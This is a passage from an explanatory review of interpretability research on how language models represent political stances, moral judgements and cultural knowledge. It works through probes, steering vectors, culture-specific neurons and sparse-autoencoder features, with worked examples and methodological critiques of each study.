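|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market | Taxes, jobs |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation | Immigration, foreign policy |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority | Guns, abortion |
| Society | Progress | Tradition | Religion, education |

They built a dataset of about 10,000 items covering 17 topics, with left-leaning and right-leaning statements on each, and learned a separate vector for each dimension in eight open models. The first of their three methods took the difference between the average activations for left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The second took the difference in activations within each left-right pair and found the direction along which those differences varied most. The third trained a linear probe.

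A plot from Llama 3 8B shows why the dimensions are separated. Right-leaning statements about markets overlapped with left-leaning statements about civil liberty, presumably because both value freedom from the state. A probe trained on both topics together would receive opposite labels for similar activations. Hu and colleagues report that their separate vectors distinguish such cases, can steer the models' text, and classify new statements well, including statements unlike those in training.

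This makes "political slant" more specific, but each dimension has its own topics, so two vectors may differ partly because taxes and abortion are different subjects. It also doesn't show whether a model prefers a position or only recognizes it. Hu and colleagues describe the vectors as a way to detect a model's internal stance, but each label describes the statement in the prompt, and a model can represent a statement as pro-market without endorsing it. Testing for endorsement would require showing that the model's activations on neutral prompts predict which side it takes.

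### A plane between right and wrong

A study of moral values comes closer to this test, because it compares activations with the model's own verdicts. Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, trained probes on sentences in which people describe something they did, labelled as right ("I protected people") or wrong ("I beat up people"). The labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. A linear probe separates the two groups with a hyperplane, which is the equivalent, in a space of thousands of dimensions, of a flat sheet in three. The probe's weights θ are perpendicular to the hyperplane and point towards the ethical side.

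The most accurate probe across the twelve models was in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It classified 82.3% of new sentences correctly, compared with about 52% for always choosing the more common label. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers.

Ramezani and Xu then took 1,818 short scenes based on the customs of 75 countries. In one, Emily brings a friend flowers and presents them with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. For each scene they computed

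alignment = cosine similarity between the scene's activation and θ

and asked the model whether the behaviour was acceptable. They measured its answer as the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no), which is positive when "yes" is more likely.

Llama 2 13B Instruct was more likely to approve of scenes on the ethical side of the plane, whether or not the culture in question approved of them. The scenes it wrongly rejected had lower alignment than those it rightly accepted, by about 1.1 standard deviations. The scenes it wrongly accepted had higher alignment than those it rightly rejected, by about 1.4 standard deviations. Alignment correlated with the tendency to answer "yes" at 0.545 for acceptable behaviour and 0.588 for unacceptable behaviour. (Ramezani and Xu report the first as −0.545 because they measure the tendency to answer "no" for acceptable behaviour.)

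Most other models showed the same pattern, and it tended to be stronger in models trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Gemma-2 was an exception. Ramezani and Xu suggest this training makes a model's moral judgements more rigid, and they see the greatest problems for non-Western and low-income regions.

This is much better evidence about what a model favours than the political probes provide, because the direction predicts the model's own approval. But the scenes leave out the country where they take place, so the model can do little more than judge good manners in general, and some mistakes are unavoidable. The plane may also reflect something as simple as pleasant wording, which could affect both the activations and the answers. However, Ramezani and Xu report that changing the activations to align cultural norms more closely with the ethics direction improved the models'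 answers, which is evidence that the direction affects the verdict.

One plane can't show what kind of moral reasoning a model uses. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) studied this in two much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They had the models reason about moral questions in four steps, and another model scored each step by dividing 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics. Probes on the activations predicted these scores with an error 17 to 22% below that of a baseline that used only the typical division for each step, which is a modest gain. The leading theory changed between steps more than half of the time, so the models show little sign of holding to a single moral theory.

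### Dilemmas in place of questionnaires

Direct questions about values produce refusals and evasive answers. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, replaced these questions with practical dilemmas. For example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a scenario in which a company wants to swap religious holidays for elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the change.

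The scenarios cover the ten survey items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and take place in families, workplaces or legal settings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted them in English, and the researchers selected 600. They used 300 to build steering vectors and the other 300 to test three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B).

Each dilemma has an option A and an option B, in random order. Dang and colleagues don't let the model write an answer. They take the scores, called logits, that it gives to the tokens "A" and "B" and compute

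P = e^(z₊) / (e^(z₊) + e^(z₋))

where z₊ is the logit for the secular-rational or self-expression option and z₋ the logit for the traditional or survival option. With logits of 2 and 1, P is 0.73. A model can't refuse or choose a neutral answer under this method, so P is closer to a preference than anything a political probe measures. It's still a property of the output, as in the fill-in-the-blank tests of Arora and colleagues, and two logits don't give access to a hidden opinion.

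The validation results were mixed. Two people and an AI model checked the 300 test scenarios, and 296 passed by majority vote. Dang and colleagues also gave 65 Vietnamese respondents both the survey items and a sample of the dilemmas. For six of the ten items, respondents' survey answers were significantly related to their choices in the dilemmas. But for trust, one of those six, the correlation was negative (−0.30), so people who gave more trusting survey answers tended to choose the less trusting option.

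All three models looked more secular and more oriented to self-expression in the dilemmas than in direct questions. Some of this difference may come from the conversion to map positions. Dang and colleagues scale P linearly to the survey item's range, so on a ten-point item a P of 0.99 becomes 9.9. But P measures how consistently the model prefers one of two options, not how strongly it holds a view. Someone who would always choose to permit abortion in a particular case may not think abortion is always justifiable.

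Dang and colleagues steered the models with one vector for each axis of the map. To get these vectors, they paired each training scenario with both of its options and averaged the differences between the activations. They added the vectors at four layers near the middle of each model. In some runs they also used a prompt describing a typical person from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam.

The combination often moved the models much closer to the country's survey position. For India, Qwen's distance fell from 3.59 to 0.63 map units and Gemma's from 3.66 to 0.75, but Llama's only from 2.45 to 1.86. For each model and country, the researchers chose the strength of the push that brought the model closest to the target on other scenarios. A model can reach India's position on the map without giving India's answers, because many combinations of ten answers produce the same two coordinates. In the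 worst case, steering also lowered Gemma's accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test from 60.8% to 53.0%.

### Why does pushing one axis move the other?

Dang and colleagues expected that a vector for self-expression would move a model along that axis and leave the traditional–secular axis alone. Instead, both positions changed. They measured this with an entanglement ratio:

E = (size of the shift along the other axis) / (size of the shift along the intended axis)

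An E of 0 means that the intervention affects only its own axis. An E of 1 means that the side effect is as large as the intended effect. Without a country prompt, the averages were:

| Model | All scenarios | Family | Legal | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Qwen | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the models encode the two kinds of value as a coupled structure. They note that the two axes are also correlated across societies, at 0.474 in the survey data. If the models learned from text by people whose values follow this pattern, it would be natural for secular and self-expression values to be correlated in the models' activations too.

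The survey correlation can explain only part of the effect. A correlation of 0.474 means that a country one standard deviation above the mean on one axis is, on average, 0.474 standard deviations above the mean on the other. The models' ratios are considerably higher. The comparison is rough because the ratio uses map units instead of standard deviations and ignores whether the two shifts have the same sign.

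The map itself can create a side effect, because Dang and colleagues calculate positions by factor analysis, which generally gives every survey item some weight on both axes. Suppose the item on homosexuality has a weight of 0.8 on the survival–self-expression axis and 0.3 on the other. If steering raises that answer by one unit and changes nothing else, the model moves 0.8 along the first axis and 0.3 along the second. E is then 0.375, even though no answer about God, authority or national pride has changed.

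Overlap between the steering vectors is another likely cause. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a push of size 1 along one is also a push of size 0.7 along the other. Dang and colleagues don't report the similarity between their vectors, but it could easily be high, since the secular and self-expression options may both sound more modern or permissive than their alternatives. In their plots, steering with either vector moves a model along nearly the same curve, as we'd expect if the vectors share a large component.

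The vectors also don't seem to have quite the effects they are named for. A moderate push along the self-expression vector moved Llama 0.17 to 0.26 units towards survival. Qwen moved towards self-expression in workplace scenarios and towards survival in legal ones, so its overall shift was almost exactly zero, which makes any ratio with that shift as the denominator very unstable.

Steering might also just make the models worse at choosing, which would pull every P towards 0.5 and move both coordinates towards the middle together. This can't fully explain the shift, because Dang and colleagues found that reversing the vector reversed it, whereas damage should have a similar effect in both directions.

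The evidence for a coupling inside the model is weaker than the ratios suggest. Adding a country prompt reduced Llama's ratio from 0.72 to 0.53, and to 0.36 in legal scenarios, so the coupling varies with the prompt. A prompt may even change the directions, as *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found when models adopted liberal or conservative viewpoints. Dang and colleagues also report the coupling when they use prompts alone, but their country descriptions mention values from both axes, so we should expect both to move.

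A fairly simple experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could remove from the self-expression vector whatever it shares with the secular vector, steer with the remainder, and look at the answers to individual items instead of the map position. If the answers about God and authority still changed, and a random vector of the same length didn't have this effect, the entanglement would probably come from the model's later computation. If those answers no longer changed, the entanglement would come mostly from the overlap between the two vectors.

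## Are there neurons for cultures, separate from neurons for languages?

The political and moral directions combine thousands of numbers. Other researchers look for culture in single neurons, which would be easier to find and switch off. A neuron is one of the intermediate numbers a layer computes to produce its update. Most of these studies use the neurons in a layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, rather than its attention heads. An MLP neuron's value is a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector, passed through a function that keeps large positive results and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The neuron "fires" on a token when its value is above zero. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of these neurons.

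In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported "region neurons" in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each one responded to a part of the world, whether it appeared in a photograph or as a written place name. Such neurons are harder to identify in a language model. Text about life in Turkey is mostly in Turkish, so a neuron that fires on Turkish proverbs, recipes and rules of etiquette may be responding only to Turkish word endings rather than to Turkish culture.

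### Subtracting the language neurons

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for language neurons and culture neurons separately, then removed the overlap. They found the language neurons by calculating an existing score on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For the culture neurons, they applied the same score to MUREL, their own collection of 85.2 million tokens from 69 datasets. MUREL covers six cultures, each paired with a language: English, German, Danish, Russian, Persian and Chinese. Its texts include proverbs, poems, etiquette rules and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as the German for "Family is important in my life".

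The score measures how selectively a neuron fires. If p_m is the share of culture m's tokens on which the neuron fires, then

q_m = p_m / (sum of p over all cultures)

score = −(sum over cultures of q_m × log q_m)

This is the entropy of the q values. It is 0 if the neuron fires for only one culture and highest if the neuron fires equally often for all cultures.

Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of Danish tokens, 5% of Persian tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. Dividing each share by their total, 40%, gives q values of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, so the score is 0.22 + 0.26 + 0.26 = 0.74. A neuron that fired equally often for all three would score log 3, or 1.10. Namazifard and Galke keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, provided they fire often enough for at least one culture.

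If our neuron makes this list, its activity on Wikipedia text determines whether it stays. If it fires on 30% of the tokens in Danish Wikipedia and 5% in each of the other two, it counts as a language neuron and is removed. If it fires on 10% of the tokens in each language, it stays as a "pure" culture neuron. On average across four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure.

Namazifard and Galke then set the chosen neurons to zero and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Higher perplexity means worse predictions. Switching off a culture's neurons raised perplexity on that culture's texts and barely changed it on other cultures' texts. Switching off the pure neurons alone produced about 76.3% of the increase, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

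These neurons clearly help the models predict particular texts, but it's less clear that culture is the reason. MUREL contains slang, dialect and poetry, which are rare on Wikipedia. A neuron that responds to informal Danish would remain after the subtraction, as would one that falls just outside the lowest 1% on Wikipedia. Namazifard and Galke also found no pure neuron that all six cultures share, and conclude that cultural representations are highly specific. But the score excludes neurons that fire equally for every culture, so their method almost guaranteed that they would find none.

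The score also tends to select neurons that respond to the surface of a text. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used it to find neurons for Hindi and other languages, first in their usual script and then in Latin letters. Typically, fewer than 30% of all the neurons selected for a language were in both sets. Neurons that detect the language itself should have been in both, because the words were the same. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less than changing the script did. If the score mainly finds neurons that respond to letters and common words when researchers use it for languages, it may do the same for cultures.

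### Keeping the language constant

Another solution is to ask about every culture in the same language. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, using three models that answer questions about images. The questions, all in English, covered 25 cultural groups. One question included a picture of tilgul, an Indian sesame sweet.

With language held constant, the neurons selected by the entropy score were almost entirely unspecific to a culture. In LLaVA, one of the three models, switching them off lowered accuracy by 4.43 percentage points on the target culture and 4.44 points on the others. The difference was also below half a point in the other two models.

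Zhao and colleagues had more success with a different score, a neuron's highest firing rate minus its second highest. For the neuron in our example, this is 30% − 5%, or 25 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-VL, switching off the neurons selected this way lowered accuracy by 5.52 points on questions about the target culture and by only 0.64 on questions about the others. So some models seem to have neurons that matter more for one culture than for others. But the effect is fairly small compared with Qwen's original accuracy of about 60%, and it was even smaller in LLaVA.

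### Neurons that correct answers depend on

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that counting how often a neuron fires is the wrong approach. Every token of a Danish text is in Danish, but only a few may say anything about Denmark. They instead estimate how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer:

s = n × (∂P / ∂n)

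Here n is the neuron's value, P is the probability of the correct answer, and the derivative is the rate at which P changes with n. If n is 2 and P rises by 0.03 per unit of n, then s is 0.06, so setting the neuron to zero should lower P by about 6 percentage points. This is an estimate because the rate may change as n approaches zero. But the researchers can calculate it for all neurons at once, whereas testing them individually in Gemma 3 12B would take more than a million runs.

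Yamamoto and colleagues used English multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge about 16 countries and regions. One is about a common snack for preschool children in the UK. A neuron can score highly on this question just because it helps with the multiple-choice format or responds to the letters "UK". To correct for the format, they subtracted each neuron's score on the same items with the question removed. To correct for country names, they wrote short passages that mention countries but require no cultural knowledge, and dropped neurons that scored highly on them. In one passage, Matthew applies for internships in two countries, and the model has to identify which one he went to.

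This second control made a large difference in some models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy on the passages from 100% to 0% without the control, but only to 96% with it.

The remaining "culture-general" neurons contribute to answers about many cultures. They make up less than 1% of the neurons in each of the six models, mostly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues found them with questions about food, work and sport, and tested them on BLEnD's other topics, such as family and education, and on six other benchmarks, including these three:

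| Accuracy before → after (%) | BLEnD | CulturalBench | CommonsenseQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 64.2 → 37.9 | 78.1 → 62.0 | 79.7 → 75.1 | 75.4 → 72.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.4 → 40.0 | 81.3 → 69.8 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.4 → 90.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66.0 → 35.8 | 76.9 → 57.1 | 81.8 → 75.2 | 71.3 → 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 → 32.2 | 70.5 → 36.9 | 76.7 → 52.0 | 64.4 → 48.6 |
| phi-4 | 63.9 → 35.1 | 78.3 → 57.7 | 80.4 → 70.6 | 89.2 → 85.8 |
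| Falcon3 10B | 58.0 → 35.5 | 71.7 → 56.8 | 79.7 → 71.9 | 74.6 → 70.3 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 20 | 50 |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered BLEnD scores by up to 30 percentage points, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons lowered them by less than 3 points on average. Scores on QNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence contains the answer to a question, changed little in most models.

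The CommonsenseQA results weaken the claim that general language ability is largely unaffected, because every model got worse and Llama lost 25 points. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that some of the benchmark's questions are partly cultural, such as one about the island country where ferrets are popular. That could explain Gemma's loss of a few points, but probably not Llama's.

Yamamoto and colleagues found the neurons with English questions, but switching them off also made the models worse at BLEnD's open questions in each culture's own language. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 36.0%, while switching off random neurons instead lowered it only to 46.3%. This is the most useful result for separating culture from language, because switching off neurons that only recognised English phrases wouldn't have this effect. So at least some of these neurons seem to support cultural knowledge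 in several languages.

The evidence about values is weaker. On a test of etiquette, all six models got worse. On a second test, in which a model predicts how people in a given country answered the World Values Survey, four got worse but phi-4 and Falcon3 improved slightly. Both tests measure knowledge of other people's norms, not the model's own values.

### Why switching off Mexico's neurons affects Spain

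Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for "culture-specific" neurons for eight countries. For Mexico, for example, they kept a neuron if its score on Mexican questions was at least half a standard deviation above its average across all 16 cultures. This is a fairly generous definition of "specific", since a neuron whose scores followed a bell curve would pass the filter for about five of the 16 cultures.

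Yamamoto and colleagues switched off each country's neurons in turn and ranked the 16 cultures by how much accuracy each one lost on BLEnD, with 1 for the largest loss. They then averaged the ranks over the six models. The target country always had the average rank closest to 1. When they switched off Mexico's neurons, Mexico's average rank was 1.17 and Spain came second with 3.83. When they switched off Spain's, the UK came second and Mexico third. They conclude that historically or geographically related cultures share neurons.

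Some of this spill-over may occur just because answers about certain countries are easy to disrupt. Spain, for example, also ranked second when China's neurons were switched off, while South Korea was near the bottom. To allow for this, we can compare each country's rank with its usual one. Mexico's average rank was 4.33 when Spain's neurons were switched off but 8.6 for those of the six other countries, so the link between Spain and Mexico is probably real. Indonesia shows little sign of a regional link, since switching off its neurons in Gemma 3 12B affected other Asian cultures about as much as the rest of the world.

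### Cultural knowledge and later training

If cultural knowledge depends on particular parts of a model, training those parts for another purpose might damage that knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on QNLI, and separately on recognising paraphrases, changing only about 10% of its parameters each time. They trained either the modules with the most culture-general neurons or modules with none. Gemma improved at the new task either way, but its scores on cultural benchmarks fell when they trained the modules with the most culture-general neurons, and hardly changed when they trained the modules with none.

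The damage depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. At a lower rate, neither choice did much harm, and at a higher rate both eventually did. The two groups of modules also differed in more than their number of culture neurons. The first contained only MLPs from layers 7 to 14, while the second was mostly attention modules and included some of the last layers. Training the middle MLPs may damage factual knowledge of every kind, and the experiment can't rule this out because it didn't test non-cultural facts.

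### Where the two neuron studies disagree

Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mostly in the upper layers, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the early and middle layers. Yamamoto and colleagues therefore repeated Namazifard and Galke's method on Gemma 3 12B. About half of the culture neurons they found were pure, close to the original share, but two thirds of the pure neurons belonged to Chinese, while Danish had only 60 and German 80. Switching off the pure neurons had little effect even on MUREL's own texts. Switching off either the pure neurons or the full set of culture neurons also had little effect on cultural questions in English. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the supposed culture neurons are really language neurons.

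The failed replication isn't decisive, because the replicators used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version. Details such as text length may also have differed. But the replicators' suspicion fits the other evidence about the entropy score, which separated cultures little better than chance once Zhao and colleagues kept the language constant.

The choice of test may explain some of the disagreement. Perplexity depends on every token in a text, so a neuron that helps predict Danish spelling affects it a lot, but that neuron doesn't help answer an English multiple-choice question about Denmark. Namazifard and Galke may therefore have found neurons that help a model write the way Danes do, while Yamamoto and colleagues may have found neurons that help it answer questions about Danes.

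### One question in seven languages

A third study seems to contradict the idea that a model's cultural knowledge is shared across languages. In *Language over Content*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) turned 50 BLEnD questions into unfinished statements, such as "The most famous football player in the UK is". They made versions about seven countries and translated each version into all seven countries' languages, treating American and British English, for example, as separate languages. They then traced how the small model Gemma 2 2B completed each statement.

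Each trace, or path, is a network of connections between features, which are learned directions instead of single neurons. Every connection has a weight for how strongly one feature affects another, and the weights in a path add up to 1. To compare two paths, Cho and colleagues computed

overlap = (sum of the smaller weight for each connection) / (sum of the larger weight for each connection)

Suppose three connections have weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0 in one path and 0.7, 0 and 0.3 in another. Adding the smaller of the two weights for each connection gives 0.7, and adding the larger gives 1.3, so the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54.

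When Cho and colleagues asked in American English about two countries, the overlap was 0.56 for the US and the UK and 0.19 for the US and China. When they kept the country the same and changed the language, for instance from English to Chinese, the overlap never exceeded 0.03, except between varieties of the same language. They conclude that the language of a question affects the model's path much more than the country does.

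Some of the numbers probably reflect the length of the countries' names. In English, "South Korea", "North Korea", "the US" and "the UK" have two words, while "Spain", "Mexico" and "China" have one. The overlap is 0.30 to 0.56 for pairs of countries whose names have the same number of words, but only 0.15 to 0.19 for other pairs, so Spain appears closer to China than to the UK. This pattern would make sense if the method compares paths token by token, since an extra word shifts the position of everything after it. Translation changes the position of almost every word, which may help explain why the overlap between languages is close to zero.

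Even if the numbers are right, they are consistent with the existence of culture-general neurons. A path includes everything the model does to read a Korean sentence and produce a Korean word, so we should expect most of it to depend on the language. Two paths that share 2% of their weight have an overlap of only 0.02 / 1.98, or about 0.01, but that 2% could still include the features that supply the football player's name. The neurons that Yamamoto and colleagues identified make up less than 1% of a model, so a measure of the whole path could easily miss them. Cho and colleagues also didn't switch off any features, so their results show which features are active but not which ones the answer depends on.

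### What single neurons miss

The neuron studies all score neurons individually, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. For example, neuron A might fire on Persian etiquette and Danish recipes, and neuron B on Persian etiquette and Chinese poems. Neither neuron identifies Persian etiquette on its own, but the two fire together only on that subject. A linear probe that adds their activations can detect it, whereas a search for single neurons will miss it. Switching off neuron A to remove Persian etiquette would also damage the model's handling of Danish recipes.

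Whether a neuron looks specific to one culture also depends on which cultures researchers compare. MUREL includes Chinese but not Japanese texts, so a neuron that serves both cultures would look specific to Chinese culture. This is a realistic concern because *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 57.6% of the language neurons for Chinese are shared with Japanese. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which switching off the neurons for one of the two languages also made a model worse at the other.

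The culture-general neurons don't seem to have a single function either. The highest-scoring one in Gemma 3 12B contributed positively on only 29% of the BLEnD questions it was checked on, and these were spread over many topics and countries. Yamamoto and colleagues take this as a sign that it encodes various pieces of knowledge rather than acting as a general switch for cultural context.

The list of neurons also changes with the test. When Yamamoto and colleagues searched with etiquette questions instead of BLEnD, they again found about 8,000 neurons in Gemma, but only 1,347 were on both lists. That is still far more than the 60 or so expected by chance. Yet switching off only the neurons unique to the BLEnD list lowered the etiquette score from 55.4% to 51.1%. Knowledge of etiquette therefore seems to depend on many neurons that the etiquette search missed, which is one reason other researchers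 look for features spread over many neurons.

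## What do sparse autoencoders show about a model's default culture?

If knowledge of etiquette is spread over many neurons, researchers need to find the pattern of activity that represents it. A sparse autoencoder, like the one Tam used on the partisan direction, finds such patterns, called features, without labels. Researchers can estimate a model's default culture by working out which features are associated with which country.

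### Three features in two numbers

Models seem to represent many more features than they have neurons. They can do this through superposition, which *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes as several overlapping features compressed into the same neuron. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, but the model has to represent three subjects:

tea = (1, 0)

rice = (−0.5, 0.87)

baseball = (−0.5, −0.87)

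The first number changes with all three subjects and the second with both rice and baseball, so neither stands for a single subject. But the three directions are far apart, so if a sentence is about only one subject, it's easy to tell which.

A sparse autoencoder recovers the subjects in two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and a decoder uses f to rebuild the activation:

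f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In our example, both matrices contain the three directions and the constants b are zero. A sentence about tea at strength 2 has the activation (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into (2, 0, 0). The decoder multiplies the tea direction by 2, which recovers the original activation, (2, 0).

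This works less well when several features are active. A sentence about both tea and rice, each at strength 2, has the activation (1, 1.74). The encoder gives about (1, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds only (0.5, 0.87), half the correct size. Training therefore encourages solutions in which few features are active, by minimising

(sum of the squared differences between h and ĥ) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

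The first part of the training objective rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two alternatives to this penalty: keeping only the K largest strengths, or setting every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

The features come without names. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most or by intervening along its direction. Neuronpedia, a public website, provides automatically generated labels for the features of many published autoencoders.

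### Which features identify a country?

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (Khanuja, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used published autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B, the main model in their analysis, have about 16,000 features at each of 42 layers.

The study used 4,334 statements about 22 countries to find features related to culture. About half came from CANDLE, a collection of cultural statements found by searching for country names. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the other half, with instructions to describe lesser-known customs without naming the country, its cities or its landmarks. These additions reduced the influence of country names. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, 14.11% of the features selected with CANDLE alone came from the earliest layer, compared with 0.17% for the full collection. But about half of the data therefore reflects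 which customs another language model associates with each country.

Khanuja and colleagues first checked whether Gemma's activations distinguish the countries. They removed country names from the statements and trained a linear probe to choose among the 22 labels. Its macro-F1 score, which combines precision and recall and gives each country equal weight, was 53.2%, compared with about 4.5% for guessing. A perfect score is impossible because many customs exist in several countries, and the labels also overlap, with England, Scotland and the United Kingdom all on the list.

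They then recorded each feature's highest activation on any token of a statement and calculated how much this tells us about the country. This quantity is the mutual information:

I = sum over a and c of P(a, c) × log [P(a, c) / (P(a) × P(c))]

Here a is the feature's activation and c is the country. Suppose we have 100 statements about Turkey and 100 about Mexico, and a feature is active on 40 of the Turkish ones and 10 of the Mexican ones. It is active on a quarter of all statements, so P(active) is 0.25. With logarithms to base 2, the four terms are:

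| | P(a, c) | P(a) × P(c) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, Turkey | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.136 |
| Active, Mexico | 0.05 | 0.125 | −0.066 |
| Inactive, Turkey | 0.30 | 0.375 | −0.097 |
| Inactive, Mexico | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.118 |

They add up to a score of 0.09 bits. A feature active on every Turkish statement and no Mexican one would score 1 bit, and a feature active equally often on both would score 0. Khanuja and colleagues ranked all features by this score and kept the highest until they had 10% of the total.

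The choice of statements affects which features are selected. Of the 4,473 features selected in Gemma-2-2B with CANDLE alone, only 888 were also selected with the full collection. However, Khanuja and colleagues report that the highest-ranked features were largely the same.

### Which country does an answer resemble?

For each country, Khanuja and colleagues averaged the selected features over its statements, which gives a list of numbers they call a prototype. They illustrate the next steps with three invented prototypes, whose numbers stand for rice, baseball and tea:

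Japan = (4.67, 0, 1.67)

United States = (0, 4.33, 0)

United Kingdom = (0, 0, 5.00)

Some features are active in text about any country, so the method subtracts the average prototype, here (1.56, 1.44, 2.22), from each country's prototype. It subtracts the same average from the activations of a model's answer, then compares the result with each adjusted prototype by cosine similarity. If an answer about a warm cup of tea gives (0, 0, 8), it becomes (−1.56, −1.44, 5.78). Its similarity is 0.96 to the United Kingdom, −0.28 to Japan and −0.60 to the United States, so the method classifies it as British.

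They applied this to Gemma-2-9B's answers to creative writing prompts that name no country, such as a request for a story about a boy and his kite. The closest prototype was the United States for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. Together that is 60%, compared with about 9% if the answers were spread evenly over the 22 countries. When the prompt began with the user's home country, one of the 22, the two still accounted for 35% of answers.

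This is reasonable evidence of an Anglophone default, but the exact percentages depend on the study's design. Twelve of the 22 countries are in Western Europe, North America (excluding Mexico) or Australia. None are in South America or sub-Saharan Africa, so a story that sounded Brazilian or Nigerian would have to be assigned to another country. The prompts were in English, and one asked about the Titanic, a British ship on its way to New York.

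Many of the other prompts hardly involve culture, such as those asking for an explanation of photosynthesis or a sport to play on the moon. The centring step can misclassify answers to these. In the toy example, a text that activates none of the three features becomes (−1.56, −1.44, −2.22). Its similarity is 0.26 to the United States, −0.14 to Japan and −0.16 to the United Kingdom. The method would therefore classify a text without any cultural content as American, because the American prototype overlaps least with the average. Khanuja and colleagues don't report how strongly the real answers activated the cultural features, so it's unclear how many of the "American" answers also lack cultural content.

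### Are food and places assumptions or topics?

Most of the features that distinguish countries are about familiar subjects. One, labelled "olives and olive oil production", is common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Another, for tea, is active for 18 of the 22 countries. The features most specific to one country include ones for French cuisine, places in China and governance in Japan. Khanuja and colleagues conclude that the model has learned real cultural and agricultural groupings.

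An olive feature that is active on a sentence about olive oil only reflects the topic. It would be evidence of an assumption if it were active when nothing in the text explained it. Suppose a user asks what to cook for a family holiday without saying where they live. If a Thanksgiving feature is active before the model starts its answer, and removing it changes the suggested dish, the model was probably assuming an American user. The default-culture measurement instead uses the finished answer. If that answer mentions turkey and cranberry sauce, features for American food will be active, just as they would be if a person had written the same text. The measurement can therefore detect an American answer, but not the internal assumption that led to it.

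The Russian features come closer to showing an assumption. The most distinctive ones have labels about sanctions and international relations, even though the statements were about Russian culture. Khanuja and colleagues suggest that Russia appears in the training data mainly in the context of geopolitics. It would be interesting if a sanctions feature were active on a statement about, say, Russian tea, but the label may be too narrow. A feature for Russia in general could get a label about sanctions if the texts that activate it most happen to be news reports. Other labels look doubtful too, since one of Australia's top features in the early layers is labeled as being about India and one of Thailand's as being about African countries. We'd need to see which statements activate the sanctions feature to know whether its label is accurate.

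They also found that features for British people and organisations are less active than average on statements about East Asia. They take this as a sign that the model represents cultural identity partly through the absence of features from distant cultures. A simpler explanation is that these statements rarely mention Britain.

The published lists contain foods, places, nationalities and institutions. They contain nothing like deference to elders, even though GPT-4.1's instructions included values and social norms. Features for such values may still exist, but each would probably be active on only a few statements, so it would have low mutual information with the country even if it strongly affected the model's advice.

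### What happens without the features?

Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether models need their cultural features. They used questions about 14 cultures from BLEnD, the World Values Survey and two other sources. For each feature and culture, they calculated two differences:

specificity = (mean activation for this culture) − (mean activation for the other cultures)

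injection effect = (mean activation with the culture named) − (mean activation without it)

Features with high values on both measures counted as cultural. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the top ten such features at layer 23 reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from about 57% to 31%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model lost most of its ability to answer them. Removing ten random features had little effect.

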